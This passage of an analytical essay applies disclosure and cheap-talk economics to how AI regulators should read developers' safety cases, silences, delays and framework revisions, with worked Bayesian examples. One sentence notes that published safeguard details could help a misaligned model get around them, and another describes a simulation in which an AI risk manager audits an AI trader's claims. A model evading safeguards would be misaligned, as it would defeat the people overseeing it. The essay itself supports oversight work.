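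Disclosure can also be costly, because it may require outside verification, give competitors useful information or invite a lawsuit. In a line of models that began with Jovanovic in 1982 and Verrecchia in 1983, a fixed cost can stop the unravelling partway. In the example with scores from 0 to 100, suppose publishing costs a developer the equivalent of 10 points. A developer with a score of x is left with x − 10 if it publishes. If every developer below x stays silent, their average score is x/2, which equals x − 10 when x is 20. Developers below 20 therefore stay silent, and the regulator should credit them with 10 rather than the minimum of 0.

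Bertomeu and colleagues combine the two explanations by giving each company a private cost of disclosure, which is infinite if it has no evidence. They find that a cost does not always prevent full disclosure. If extremely bad outcomes are frequent enough, a company with a merely poor result will accept the cost of disclosing it to avoid being mistaken for one with an extremely bad result. That might apply to AI, where the worst systems could be far worse than the average one, though nobody has the data to show this. They also fitted their model to earnings forecasts by company managers. Many of the forecasts contained bad news, which the classical models rule out, so the table's assumption that companies publish good news and hide bad news is a simplification.

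### The best of five tests

A developer that submits a safety case is rarely silent altogether. It is more likely to show some results and leave out others. Suppose a test suite gives a clean result 90% of the time if a system is safe and 30% of the time if it is unsafe. One clean result then has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of safety. Now suppose the developer runs five independent suites and shows only the best. It will have a clean result to show unless all five go badly:

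> Safe system: 1 − 0.1⁵ ≈ 1.00
>
> Unsafe system: 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83
>
> Likelihood ratio: 1.00 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 1.2

With ten suites, the ratio would be about 1.03, so the clean result would be almost worthless as evidence. The regulator would receive the same document in every case.

The four missing results could have been strong evidence for either safety or danger. If all five results were clean, the ratio would be 3⁵, or 243, in favour of safety, but if only the one shown were clean, it would be about 800 in favour of danger. Knowing how many results exist protects the regulator from being misled, even if it cannot see them all. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the seller's results. In one equilibrium, the seller always shows the best few, and the buyer assumes that every hidden result is no better than the worst one shown.

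This kind of selection can happen without dishonesty. Testers who get an alarming result may look for a fault in the setup, find one and rerun the test, but not look as hard for faults when a result is reassuring. In its cybersecurity tests, Google DeepMind counted a task as solved if the model succeeded once in as many as 200 attempts. That rule selects towards alarming results, and a regulator can rely on it more.

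A developer can also choose which version of the model to test. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that sell access to their models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Seven published quantitative safety results, but none published enough for an outsider to check that it was serving the model described in its safety documents. DeepSeek, for example, has used the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 but has changed the model behind it several times. One person did the scoring. The study used only public documents and ordinary model access, so a regulator with legal powers may be able to establish more.

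In the invented case, suppose the regulator sees a one-in-three chance that the developer would leave out any test in which the model succeeded, and so would always submit a clean report. Redoing the earlier calculation with this assumption lowers the 77% only to 74%, because the report was weak evidence to begin with. The possibility of missing results lowers the regulator's confidence more when the tests are better. If the developer had used the much more searching tests that would have justified 95%, the same suspicion would lower the figure to about 85%.

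### What the drug regulator had on file

Medical researchers have measured how much selective reporting can distort evidence. A company seeking US approval for a new drug must report the results of all its mid- and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so researchers can use the FDA's files to find trials that were never published in a journal. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues took the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and searched for the matching journal articles.

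| FDA's view of the trial | Published in line with that view | Published as positive instead | Not published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 3 | 11 | 22 |

According to the journals, 94% of the trials were positive, compared with 51% according to the FDA. The published results made the drugs look 32% more effective overall than the FDA's data did, and from 11% to 69% more effective for individual drugs. The researchers could not tell whether companies and authors had failed to submit the unfavourable trials or journals had rejected them. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, a later analysis of these 74 trials and 31 newer ones, found ten trials that the FDA considered negative but journals presented as positive, because the articles left out unfavourable outcomes or replaced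 the main measure with a secondary one.

These counts also give likelihood ratios. A positive trial had a 97% chance of being published as positive, compared with 31% for a negative or questionable trial, so a positive article favoured a positive trial by a ratio of about 3. A positive trial had a 3% chance of going unpublished, compared with 61% for the others, so non-publication favoured a negative or questionable trial by a ratio of about 23. Non-publication was therefore much stronger evidence about a trial's result than a positive article was, but only someone who knew the trial existed could use it.

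A follow-up under the same title, by Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The record of one, vilazodone, looks a lot like the best-of-five problem. Two of its seven trials were positive and five were negative, and only the two positive ones appeared in journals. The company may simply have been looking for the right dose, since both published trials used 40 milligrams and three of the five unpublished ones tested 20 milligrams or less. Someone who had read only the two articles would not have known to ask about the other five trials.

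The later paper found that reporting had improved overall. Journals accurately reported 47% of negative trials for the newer drugs, up from 11% for the older ones. The exaggeration of the drugs' effect fell from 0.10 to 0.05, on the same scale as the newer drugs' effect of 0.24 in the FDA data. Requirements to register trials began in 2005, and a US law requiring companies to report results followed in 2007. These rules may explain the improvement, but the newer trials were also about three times as large, which may have made them harder to leave unpublished. California's SB 53 does not require a list of every test, so it gives officials nothing comparable to the FDA's files.

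### Whether people notice what is missing

Unravelling also requires a regulator that draws the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in laboratory experiments. A sender held private information and could disclose or withhold it, and a receiver then had to act on what the sender had disclosed, if anything. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not suspicious enough when a sender stayed silent. The researchers also asked players about their beliefs, and found that how much senders withheld closely followed what they expected receivers to do. Those expectations were accurate on average, so senders had good reason to withhold unfavourable information.

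Receivers made this mistake when they had no repeated feedback. A regulator of frontier AI is in a similar position, since it sees few major releases and may never find out what a silent developer knew. Officials paid to be suspicious may do better than the players in an experiment, but they could still misjudge how common a test is. In the earlier example, a regulator that thinks half of developers run a test when 80% do will estimate the chance of a bad system at 46%, when it should be 68%.

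*When Life Gives You AI* (2026), which studies AI markets where suppliers know more than buyers, also describes unravelling as often incomplete in practice. AI suppliers can highlight good benchmark results and say less about limitations and safety risks. The paper adds that public report cards on health-care providers influenced patients' choices but also gave providers a reason to select patients by risk. A developer that had to publish its scores might likewise pick easier tests.

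### Warnings that help a rival

A developer may also want to announce a danger it has found, but keep quiet because announcing it would reveal to competitors how far the developer has got. Ding (2026) models this choice in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, where a laboratory has verifiable evidence that its system has a dangerous capability. The laboratory is "advanced" if it has reached a technical milestone that a competitor could still match. Among laboratories with such evidence, a share q are advanced.

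If the laboratory issues a public warning, it gains a benefit b, partly because defenders can then reduce the risk of an accident that would also hurt the laboratory. It also has a reporting cost, for things like outside validation and removing sensitive details, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and C. A rival sees the warning and decides whether to speed up its own research. If it does, an advanced laboratory loses K_H, and any other laboratory loses a smaller amount, K_L, because it has less of a lead to protect. The rival speeds up only if it believes the chance that the laboratory is advanced is at least u.

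A laboratory warns if its reporting cost is less than the benefit minus the loss it expects from the rival's reaction. If x is the chance that the rival speeds up after a warning, then:

> Share of advanced laboratories that warn = (b − K_H × x) ÷ C
>
> Share of other laboratories that warn = (b − K_L × x) ÷ C

Take q = 0.6, u = 0.5, K_H = 2, K_L = 1, b = 1.5 and C = 5. If the rival never reacted, advanced and other laboratories would both warn 30% of the time. A warning would then come from an advanced laboratory 60% of the time, and the rival would want to speed up. If the rival always reacted, no advanced laboratory would warn, and the rival would have no reason to react. The model settles in between, with the rival speeding up after 37.5% of warnings. Advanced laboratories then warn 15% of the time, and the others 22.5% of the time:

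> Chance that the laboratory is advanced, given a voluntary warning
>
> = (0.6 × 0.15) ÷ (0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.225) = 0.5

If the law made every laboratory with such evidence publish it, the chance would be 0.6. A voluntary warning is weaker evidence of progress because the laboratories with the most to lose hold back more often. It is equally good evidence of the danger, which the laboratory has verified in both cases. A drawback of compulsory publication is that, at 0.6, the rival would speed up after every warning.

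A lack of warnings is not very reassuring either. In this example, only 18% of the laboratories that find a danger report it. If one evaluation in five finds a danger, silence lowers the chance that there is one from 20% to about 17%. A government could try to encourage more warnings by rewarding them, which raises b. Laboratories would then warn more often, but the rival would also react to a larger share of the warnings. The chance that a warning comes from an advanced laboratory stays at 0.5 until the rival reacts every time, which happens here when b reaches 4. An official who looked only at which laboratories were reporting would therefore not notice that the race had sped up.

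Letting laboratories also report dangers to defenders confidentially, so that the rival cannot see the report, works better in the model. In Ding's own illustration, which uses different numbers, this option cuts the rival's chance of speeding up after a public warning from 61% to 8%. It also raises the share of advanced laboratories that report a danger, publicly or confidentially, from 18% to 31%.

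All this applies only while the race is still open. If the rival could not catch up, news of the lead would discourage it, and advanced laboratories would be more eager to warn than less advanced ones. In the model, a warning certifies only the danger, but a real one, such as Anthropic's about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, can include benchmark results that directly reveal progress to rivals. Nobody has yet tested the model on data about AI companies. Ding suggests comparing public warnings with compulsory evaluation logs that an oversight body holds in confidence, which would also show a regulator what developers had chosen not to publish.

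### Secrecy for good reasons

Developers have other innocent reasons to withhold results. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) discusses several that apply to models used inside the developer's own company. Figures on how a company divides its computing power can reveal its research strategy. Details of its safeguards could help attackers or a misaligned model get around them. Some tests are also costly to run reliably, so a missing score may just mean the developer did not run the test. The invented developer has a particularly good security reason. If its model came close to explaining how to make a pathogen, a full public account of how testers got it that far would itself be dangerous.

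Most of these reasons justify keeping information from the public, but they are much weaker reasons for keeping it from a regulator that can protect a secret. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing high-level or redacted summaries, delaying some disclosures, and sharing sensitive details with trusted third parties or in private reports to regulators. They admit that these measures do not resolve one concern, that the regulator may not like what it reads. The developer's concern is understandable, but a regulator can hardly accept it as a reason to withhold information.

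A confidential channel also makes a developer's silence easier to interpret. Suppose developers with good results keep them from the public 40% of the time, for security or commercial reasons, and developers with bad results do so 90% of the time. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 2.25 in favour of bad results, which raises a 30% prior probability of bad results to 49%. Now suppose the regulator offers to read the results in confidence, and developers withhold good results only 5% of the time but bad results 80% of the time. The ratio becomes 16, and the same prior rises to 87%. These figures are made up, but silence becomes stronger evidence of bad results whenever confidentiality reduces the withholding of good results by a larger proportion than the withholding of bad ones.

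The regulator can also check whether the stated reason fits what is missing. Security is a good reason to remove the prompts and laboratory protocols from a biological weapons test, but not to hide how many tests the developer ran, on which version of the model, or how many it stopped early. A developer with real secrets could still give the regulator a numbered list of every test it started, with a reason for each missing result. In Ding's model, even news that a test found something can tempt a rival, so the list might have to be confidential too.

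*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that before outside evaluators publish their findings, the developer should have a limited time to point out factual errors and request redactions, while the evaluators keep editorial control. Readers would still not know what a redaction hid, but someone outside the company would have seen it and agreed to leave it out.

Developers may reasonably doubt that a regulator can keep their test results secret. An agency that collected every developer's notes on how to get dangerous answers out of a model would be an attractive target for thieves. Officials can reduce that risk by reading the most sensitive results on the developer's premises and taking away only the list of tests and their own conclusions.

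## When a developer's stated rationale carries information

A regulator cannot assume that a developer's stated reasons are true, even though the disclosure models assumed that everything a developer reveals is true. Suppose the hypothetical developer planned to release its model in March, waited until June, and now says, "We delayed release for safety." It may have spent those three months running more tests, or it may have run short of computing power or found that customers weren't ready to pay.

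Economists call an explanation like this cheap talk. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) uses the term for messages that cost nothing to send, bind nobody and cannot be verified, but may still change what the listener believes. A regulator can learn something from costly conduct, and the delay may have cost the developer millions, but explaining it cost the developer nothing.

Bayes' rule shows when a free explanation is worth anything. Say the regulator believes that 60% of developers are careful. If careful and careless developers would all give safety as their reason for a delay, the explanation is worth no more than the covering letter that called safety a first priority, and the figure stays at 60%. Game theorists say that the two types pool, meaning that they behave alike and so reveal nothing. If every careful developer would give this reason but only half of the careless ones would,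 the types partly separate:

> Chance that the developer is careful = 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 75%

Even if a developer's explanation is plausible, the regulator needs to know what would stop a careless developer from giving the same one. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) applies this reasoning to AI companies' ethical principles. A statement of commitment cannot signal ethical intent by itself, because it would have to correlate reliably with ethical behaviour. Rosenstock also warns against assuming that every misleading signal is deliberate, so a regulator can give a rationale no weight without accusing the developer of lying.

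### How far interests diverge

Farrell and Rabin start with a company that has to place a new employee, Sally, in a demanding job or an easy one. Only Sally knows how able she is. If she would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, and the company can ask her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim to be able, and the company learns nothing from her answer.

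A developer that wants approval whether or not its system is safe is like Sally when she wants the better-paid job. *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course notes (Wolitzky, 2024), gives Sally's situation as a case in which every equilibrium is uninformative, where an equilibrium means that neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour. But few developers are that indifferent to safety. A catastrophe would ruin the company too, so a developer may want a dangerous system held back but still accept more risk than the regulator would.

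Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information talk can convey when the speaker's and listener's interests partly differ. In the simplest version of their model, applied here to a developer and a regulator, a system's safety is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and only the developer knows it. The regulator chooses how much freedom to allow, from 0 for no release to 1 for no restrictions, and wants the freedom to match the safety. The developer wants the freedom to exceed the safety by a small amount b, called the bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the regulator's choice and the choice that side would prefer.

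Suppose a developer always wants the regulator to allow 0.1 more than its system's true rating. If the system rates 0.5 and the regulator takes claims at face value, the developer will claim 0.6. If the regulator subtracts 0.1 from every claim, the developer will claim 0.7. Precise claims therefore cannot be credible. Sobel and Crawford showed that the developer will in effect report only which interval the true rating lies in. These vaguer claims can be credible because the developer could exaggerate only by naming a higher interval, and the regulator would then allow so much more that the developer would prefer the result of telling the truth.

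Suppose there are two messages, "safe enough" and "needs restrictions", with a dividing point at x. After hearing "needs restrictions", the regulator allows x/2, the middle of the lower interval. After "safe enough", it allows (1 + x)/2. A developer exactly at x must find the two equally good, so its ideal, x + b, has to lie halfway between them:

> x + b = ½ × [x/2 + (1 + x)/2], which gives x = ½ − 2b

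With a bias of 0.1, the dividing point is 0.3, and the regulator allows either 0.15 or 0.65. A developer at 0.25 would like 0.35, which is 0.20 from the lower choice and 0.30 from the higher one, so the developer admits that its system needs restrictions. With a bias of 0.25, the dividing point falls to 0 and every developer says "safe enough". Dean (2017) derives the general limit in the lecture slides *Cheap Talk*: n messages are possible only if 2b × n × (n − 1) is less than 1.

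| Bias | Most messages possible | Dividing points | Regulator's average squared error, compared with no talk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64 | 8% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 19% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 37% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 100% |

In this model, admissions are more precise than reassurances. At a bias of 0.1, "needs restrictions" means the system is in the bottom 30% of the range, while "safe enough" means it could be anywhere in the other 70%. Wolitzky points out that the developer also does better on average when its messages convey more, because the regulator's mistakes hurt both of them. So a developer has good reason to complain if officials never believe it, but the way to fix this is to bring its interests closer to theirs.

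A regulator can often tell that a developer's bias is larger on some subjects than on others, even though nobody can measure it precisely. The developer's account of why it chose certain defences against theft of the model's weights deserves some trust, because a theft would take its most valuable asset. Its account of why it stopped testing whether a customer could use the model to make a pathogen deserves less trust, because most of the victims would be people outside the company.

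Even a developer that always wants approval may make credible comparisons. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who will buy at most one. The seller wants a sale and doesn't care which good it sells, so it can honestly say which is better, and the chance of a sale rises from one half to two thirds. A developer might likewise say truthfully whether its biological or its cyber safeguards are weaker, provided the regulator would do the same total amount of checking either way. But Wolitzky suspects that if the sender cared even slightly about which option the receiver chose, that preference would determine the message.

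A second audience can also keep a developer honest. In private, a developer might tell the regulator that its model is weak at biology and tell pharmaceutical customers that the model is an expert. In public, it has to make the same claim to both. Suppose the developer gains $60 million if the regulator thinks the model is weak, whether or not it is. If customers think the model is strong, the developer gains $100 million if they are right but only $30 million if they are wrong, because they soon cancel. The developer then does best in public by telling the truth, whether its model is strong or weak. Blume, Lai and Lim, in their 2017 survey *Strategic Information Transmission*, call this "mutual discipline" and trace it to work by Farrell and Gibbons. They also describe the opposite, "subversion", in which a second audience prevents honesty that was possible in private. Either way, the regulator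 should read what the developer tells its customers and investors.

### Farrell's test of a new statement

In any cheap-talk model, the regulator can ignore everything the developer says, and the developer then has no reason to say anything meaningful. Farrell and Rabin call this outcome absurd when the two sides share a language and have compatible interests. Real listeners begin with the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe that.

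*Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games* (Farrell, 1993) turns that question into a formal test for unexpected statements. As Lai and Lim describe it in *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games* (2018), a speaker announces, in effect, "I am one of these types." The announcement is credible if all the types it names, and no others, would do strictly better when the listener believes it than under the existing equilibrium.

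The statement "We delayed release for safety" does not help a regulator tell careful developers from careless ones if both gain equally from being believed. Suppose that a regulator who believes the statement shortens its review, which saves any developer $5 million. Careless developers then have as much reason to make the statement as careful ones. Stronger wording, such as "solely for safety", would not help, because careless developers would gain just as much from using it.

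Now suppose the regulator, once it believes the statement, also asks for the test result that prompted the delay and holds the developer to the same standard at its next release. A careful developer already has the result and would have met the standard anyway, so complying costs it $1 million and it still gains $4 million overall. A careless developer would have to spend $8 million rebuilding its testing programme and would lose $3 million overall. The same statement now carries information, because the regulator has attached a consequence that only careful developers would accept.

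A statement that makes the developer look worse is easier to believe. A careful developer with a better reason for a delay would be unlikely to write, "We delayed because our chips arrived late." Wolitzky makes a similar point about Sobel and Crawford's model, where a sender that wants to look better than it is can plausibly "confess" to being the lowest type.

Lai and Lim tested the theory in the laboratory. A sender, whose type was known only to them, sent a message to a receiver, who then chose an action. There were two possible types. In one game, both types earned 20 points if the receiver learned the sender's type and 30 if the receiver learned nothing, so both had reason to hide it. In another, one type earned 50 points if the receiver learned nothing but the other earned only 10, so trying to stay vague would reveal the sender's type. Truthful play was more common when senders had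 no credible way to disrupt it under Farrell's test, and receivers seemed to understand the senders' motives.

However, in the uniform version of Sobel and Crawford's model, no equilibrium survives the test, so a regulator cannot use it to predict what will happen. People in experiments also share more information than theory predicts. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, found that most truthful senders were acting in their own interest, given what they believed about the other players, so a regulator has little reason to count on a company's conscience. A developer may write a very different letter depending on how credulous it expects the regulator to be.

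### Particulars that someone can check

A developer can make its rationale more informative by adding details that could turn out to be false. Almost any set of records is compatible with "We delayed release for safety." The developer could instead say, "On 4 March the model completed three of twenty steps in a laboratory protocol, and after retraining it completed none." Very few sets of records are compatible with that statement, and a regulator that can demand dated test logs can check it against them.

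*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) simulated a small version of this exchange with two AI agents, a trader and a risk manager. The trader proposed deals, some of them close to the risk limits. In one condition, it attached specific claims about each deal, such as whether it was a hedge and whether its risk was within the limit, which the risk manager could check against the truth. The risk manager approved over 96% of the borderline deals that complied with the rules when the claims were attached, and at most 9% when they weren't. In the main experiment, under 1% of the deals it approved broke the rules.

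Those results are weaker evidence for audits than they appear. The risk manager had instructions to reject most borderline deals that came without claims, which largely explains the gap. When the risk manager never audited, approvals were just as high and bad approvals just as rare. Bańka and Chudziak did not test free-form explanations on their own, and when they raised the reward for cheating, they kept the audit rate at 30%. The experiment shows that specific claims can lead a cautious reviewer to approve good proposals it would otherwise reject, but it does not establish how often the reviewer has to check those claims.

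### How often a regulator must check

The audit rate that deters a false rationale follows from what the developer stands to gain and lose. Let G be the gain if the regulator believes the false rationale, F the fine, and p the chance that an audit exposes it. A developer that gets away with it keeps G. One that the regulator catches loses G and pays F. Lying does not pay if:

> (1 − p) × G − p × F ≤ 0, which gives p ≥ G ÷ (G + F)

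Bańka and Chudziak's condition reduces to the same formula when a false report costs as much to prepare as a true one. If an earlier release is worth $100 million to the developer, the required rates are:

| Fine | Audit rate needed |
| --- | --- |
| $1 million | 99% |
| $100 million | 50% |
| $400 million | 20% |
| $900 million | 10% |

A fine of $1 million, the most that SB 53 allows per violation, therefore adds almost no deterrence beyond taking back the $100 million, and the regulator would have to check nearly every rationale. If the regulator could not take that money back, because the developer had already released the model and collected the revenue, the audit rate multiplied by the fine would have to exceed $100 million. No audit rate would then make a $1 million fine sufficient, and a $400 million fine would need a rate of 25% instead of 20%.

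The formula also assumes that an audit always finds the falsehood. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a fault in an inspected control 80% of the time. The chance of catching a given fault is 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%, in one audit and 69% over three yearly audits. With a 32% chance of detection, deterring a lie worth $100 million would take a fine of about $213 million. A 69% chance spread over three years deters less than the same chance in a single audit, because a developer caught in the third year would already have benefited from the lie for two years.

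Motives are harder to audit than controls. Company records can show that a test took place on a certain date, but they may not show whether the test was the reason for a delay. If even a full investigation would expose a false motive only one time in ten, the regulator could investigate every developer and still need a $900 million fine to deter false claims. The regulator would do better to ask for reasons that refer to events, because events leave records.

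Raising fines can lead a regulator to audit less. Suppose that an audit costs the regulator $1 million and that catching a false rationale is worth $10 million to it. It will want to audit only if it thinks that more than 10% of rationales are false. If fewer were false, it would stop auditing and developers would start lying, while if more were false, it would audit everyone and developers would stop lying. The equilibrium is therefore 10% false rationales, whatever the fine. Quadrupling the fine from $100 million to $400 million only reduces the share of developers audited from 50% to 20%. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) calls this the "paradox of penalties" and notes that laboratory experiments only partly support it: higher punishment does reduce inspection, but offenders respond to penalties more than the theory predicts. A law that fixed the audit rate in advance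 would avoid the problem, because the regulator could no longer cut audits when fines rose.

Penalties rarely make developers completely truthful. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds a penalty for lying to Crawford and Sobel's model, which might come from random audits, the work of falsifying figures, or a dislike of lying. Nearly every sender still exaggerates. The receiver expects this and discounts every claim, so a sender that told the truth would look worse than it is. Senders with less favorable information exaggerate by different amounts, and the receiver can work out the truth from their claims. Those with the most favorable information make the same highest claims, so the receiver can't tell them apart. As the penalty grows, claims move closer to the truth and fewer senders make those highest claims. A regulator may therefore learn more from a developer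 that claims its safeguards stop "most" attacks than from one of several that claim to stop them all.

*Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result. In its model, a sender's payoff falls when its report departs from a private reference point, such as the score that a company's own risk model produces. Even a very small reduction can let the receiver learn almost everything, but only if senders inflate their reports enormously. Safety claims have less room for inflation because nobody can claim to be safer than perfectly safe. Kartik's model, in which many senders make the highest possible claim, therefore seems the better guide to them.

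### Reputation and promises

A developer that will need the regulator's trust again has more to lose from lying than a fine. Suppose being believed is worth $100 million to a developer at each release, and a developer caught giving a false rationale loses that benefit at the next four releases. That loss works like a $400 million fine, so a 20% chance of being caught is enough to deter the lie, even without an actual fine. In general, if n future releases are at stake, the required chance is 1 ÷ (n + 1).

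This depends on the later releases mattering as much as the present one. If the developer thinks the current model will decide who leads the industry, or if it may run out of money by the spring, n is close to zero. Bańka and Chudziak suggest that a reviewer could let its audit rate fall towards zero as an agent builds a reputation for honesty. For frontier AI that would be risky, since a developer could be truthful about several minor models and then use the trust it had earned to mislead the reviewer about the one that mattered. Reputation also works only if false rationales are discovered, because one that nobody exposes improves a developer's standing as much as a true one does.

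A promise also raises the question of whether the developer will want to keep it. Farrell and Rabin call a promise "self-committing" if the speaker has reason to carry it out once the listener believes it. In their example of a joint project, two partners each get 7 if both work hard, but a partner who slacks while the other works gets 8. The speaker would rather slack whatever the other does, so "I will work hard" is not credible. A developer's promise to slow down if its rivals do has the same weakness when the only developer to keep going would win the market.

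A binding commitment can fix this, and it can also distinguish careful developers from careless ones. Suppose the invented developer agrees to let an outside evaluator decide whether its next model is fit for release, and a refusal would cost it $100 million. A careful developer expects a refusal 2% of the time, so signing costs it $2 million on average. A careless one expects a refusal 40% of the time, so signing costs it $40 million. If the regulator's trust is worth $10 million to either developer today, only the careful one signs. The agreement has to be enforceable, and the developer must not be able to choose a lenient evaluator, or the two expected costs will converge again.

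### Rationales as leads

Regulators could reasonably argue that a developer's rationale can be useful even if it proves nothing. It may help an official decide what to investigate, and once it is on file, officials can check it against later evidence.

A developer's explanation of its revisions directs readers' attention, but the developer chooses which changes to highlight. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of developers' safety frameworks. Eight revisions came with an explanation but no marked-up text, and they contained 392 material changes to commitments. For 64% of these changes, a reader of the explanation alone could not have identified what had changed and in which direction. That share was 70% for changes that weakened a commitment and 52% for changes that strengthened one. For 30% of all 392 changes, the explanation did not mention even the general kind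 of commitment involved.

Anthropic's move from version 2.2 to version 3.0 of its framework is a good example, because the company explained at length why it was loosening commitments that had applied regardless of what rivals did. By Zhu's count, the revision made 86 material changes, 58 of which a reader could not have identified from the explanation. One was the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. An official who relied on the explanation would have learned a lot about the changes Anthropic chose to discuss but would have missed this removal.

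Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything, and the people who write such explanations may just describe what they were thinking about. The exact percentages are also uncertain, because Zhu was the only human to code the changes and the language models that rechecked the work often differed on whether an announcement was full or partial. The finding that weakenings were harder to spot held in those checks.

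California requires large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks within 30 days, and the European code calls for a changelog of how and why a framework changed. A developer can satisfy either with a general account of its reasons. Zhu proposes also requiring developers to list every material change and its direction. The regulator could then use the rationale to understand the list, and direct some of its checks to changes the rationale doesn't mention. If it checked only the changes mentioned in the rationale, a careless developer would soon learn to mention only harmless ones.

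When Google DeepMind revised its framework, it said it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Zhu found that the revision had removed the figures from one threshold, which changed from an acceleration of research by, for example, a factor of two over 2020–2024 rates to a substantial acceleration over "historical rates". Zhu could make that comparison because DeepMind had described the change publicly and the older text was still available.

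A specific rationale can therefore become evidence later even if it was worth nothing on the day. Return to the regulator that thinks a developer 60% likely to be careful. Both types give the same detailed reason for a delay, so the figure does not move. The regulator then asks for the records. Suppose they would contradict the reason for 2% of careful developers, through honest mistakes, and for 30% of careless ones:

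> Records contradict the reason: odds of 1.5 × (0.02 ÷ 0.30) = 0.1, or 9% careful
>
> Records are consistent with it: odds of 1.5 × (0.98 ÷ 0.70) = 2.1, or 68% careful

The regulator's confidence in the developer can fall much further than it can rise, so requesting the records is useful mainly for catching careless developers. The regulator also has to get the reason in writing before the developer knows which records will be requested, because someone who has already seen the data can usually write a persuasive account of it. If the developer says only that it delayed "for safety", the records will almost never contradict it, whether the developer is careful or careless, and the regulator's confidence will still be about 60% after it has read them all.

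## Rationales written after the results are known

A developer can mislead a regulator without hiding anything. Suppose outside red-teamers attack a developer's safeguards in five rounds. They get through in the first two and fail in the last three, and the regulator sees all five results. The developer says that only the last three rounds count because its engineers rebuilt the safeguards after round two. This explanation fits the results, but the developer wrote it after seeing when the attacks stopped working.

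The regulator and the developer have the same information, unlike in cheap talk, and the developer supplies only an interpretation of it. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, call this "model persuasion", where a "model" is an interpretation of the data rather than an AI system.

### Fit and movement

In their theory, an account assigns one probability to the observed data if the system is safe and another if it is unsafe. The account's fit is the average of these two probabilities, weighted by the listener's prior beliefs. The listener starts with a default account and switches to the persuader's if it fits at least as well. The listener then applies Bayes' rule as though the chosen account were true, without considering who wrote it or when.

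A developer therefore wants an account that fits well and also moves the regulator's belief a long way, but it can't have as much as it likes of both. By Bayes' rule:

> Posterior belief in safety = prior belief × (probability of the data if safe) ÷ fit

The probability of the data if the system is safe can't be more than 1, so the posterior can't be more than the prior divided by the fit. The same holds for the belief that the system is unsafe. Rearranging gives a cap:

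> Fit ≤ the smallest value of (prior ÷ posterior), across "safe" and "unsafe"

If an account makes the data unsurprising, the data give the listener little reason to change their mind.

Suppose the developer wants to raise the regulator's belief that the system is safe from 0.5 to 0.9. Dividing the starting belief by the target gives 0.5 ÷ 0.9 = 0.56 for "safe" and 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5 for "unsafe", and the fit can't exceed the smaller ratio. The developer reaches that limit by claiming that a safe system would always produce these results and an unsafe one would produce them 11% of the time. If the regulator's default account gives the results a probability of 0.3, the regulator adopts the developer's account, which fits better. But if the regulator starts at 0.2, the limit falls to 0.2 ÷ 0.9 = 0.22, and the regulator keeps the default. The developer could then raise the belief to at most 0.2 ÷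 0.3 = 0.67.

A clean test report leaves little room for this kind of persuasion. In the earlier calculation, the regulator gave the report a probability of 0.865 and started out 70% confident that the model lacked the ability. No better-fitting account could raise its confidence above 0.70 ÷ 0.865, or 81%, only four points more than the 77% it reached on its own. The danger is greater with mixed results, such as when the model completed some of the hazardous steps in some trials but never finished the whole protocol.

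### Why a true account can fit worse

Schwartzstein and Sunderam's main example has the same pattern as the five red-team rounds. An entrepreneur's first two start-ups failed and the next three succeeded, and an investor initially considers every success rate equally likely. In truth, the success rate is the same for all five. Under that account, the record has a probability of 1.7%, and the next start-up has a 57% chance of succeeding. Under a persuader's claim that the rate changed after the second start-up, those figures rise to 8.3% and 80%. An investor open to any account could end up with a forecast of 99%.

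The true account fits worse because it spreads its probability over all the sequences that chance could have produced. The persuader has seen the actual sequence and can write an account that makes it likely. More data can make this problem worse. If twenty results are pure coin tosses, the true account gives the actual sequence a probability of about one in a million. A developer could then raise a fully open-minded regulator's belief in safety from one in a thousand to near certainty with an account that still fits the results better than the true one.

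More data constrains the developer if everyone agrees how to interpret it. A regulator that requests thousands of extra transcripts without settling what would count as a dangerous answer may be giving the developer more material to support a favorable interpretation.

The developer's account of the five rounds may still be true, since engineers do rebuild safeguards after a break-in. Regulators could confirm it with a dated change log, but not from its agreement with the red-team results.

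### What an opponent adds

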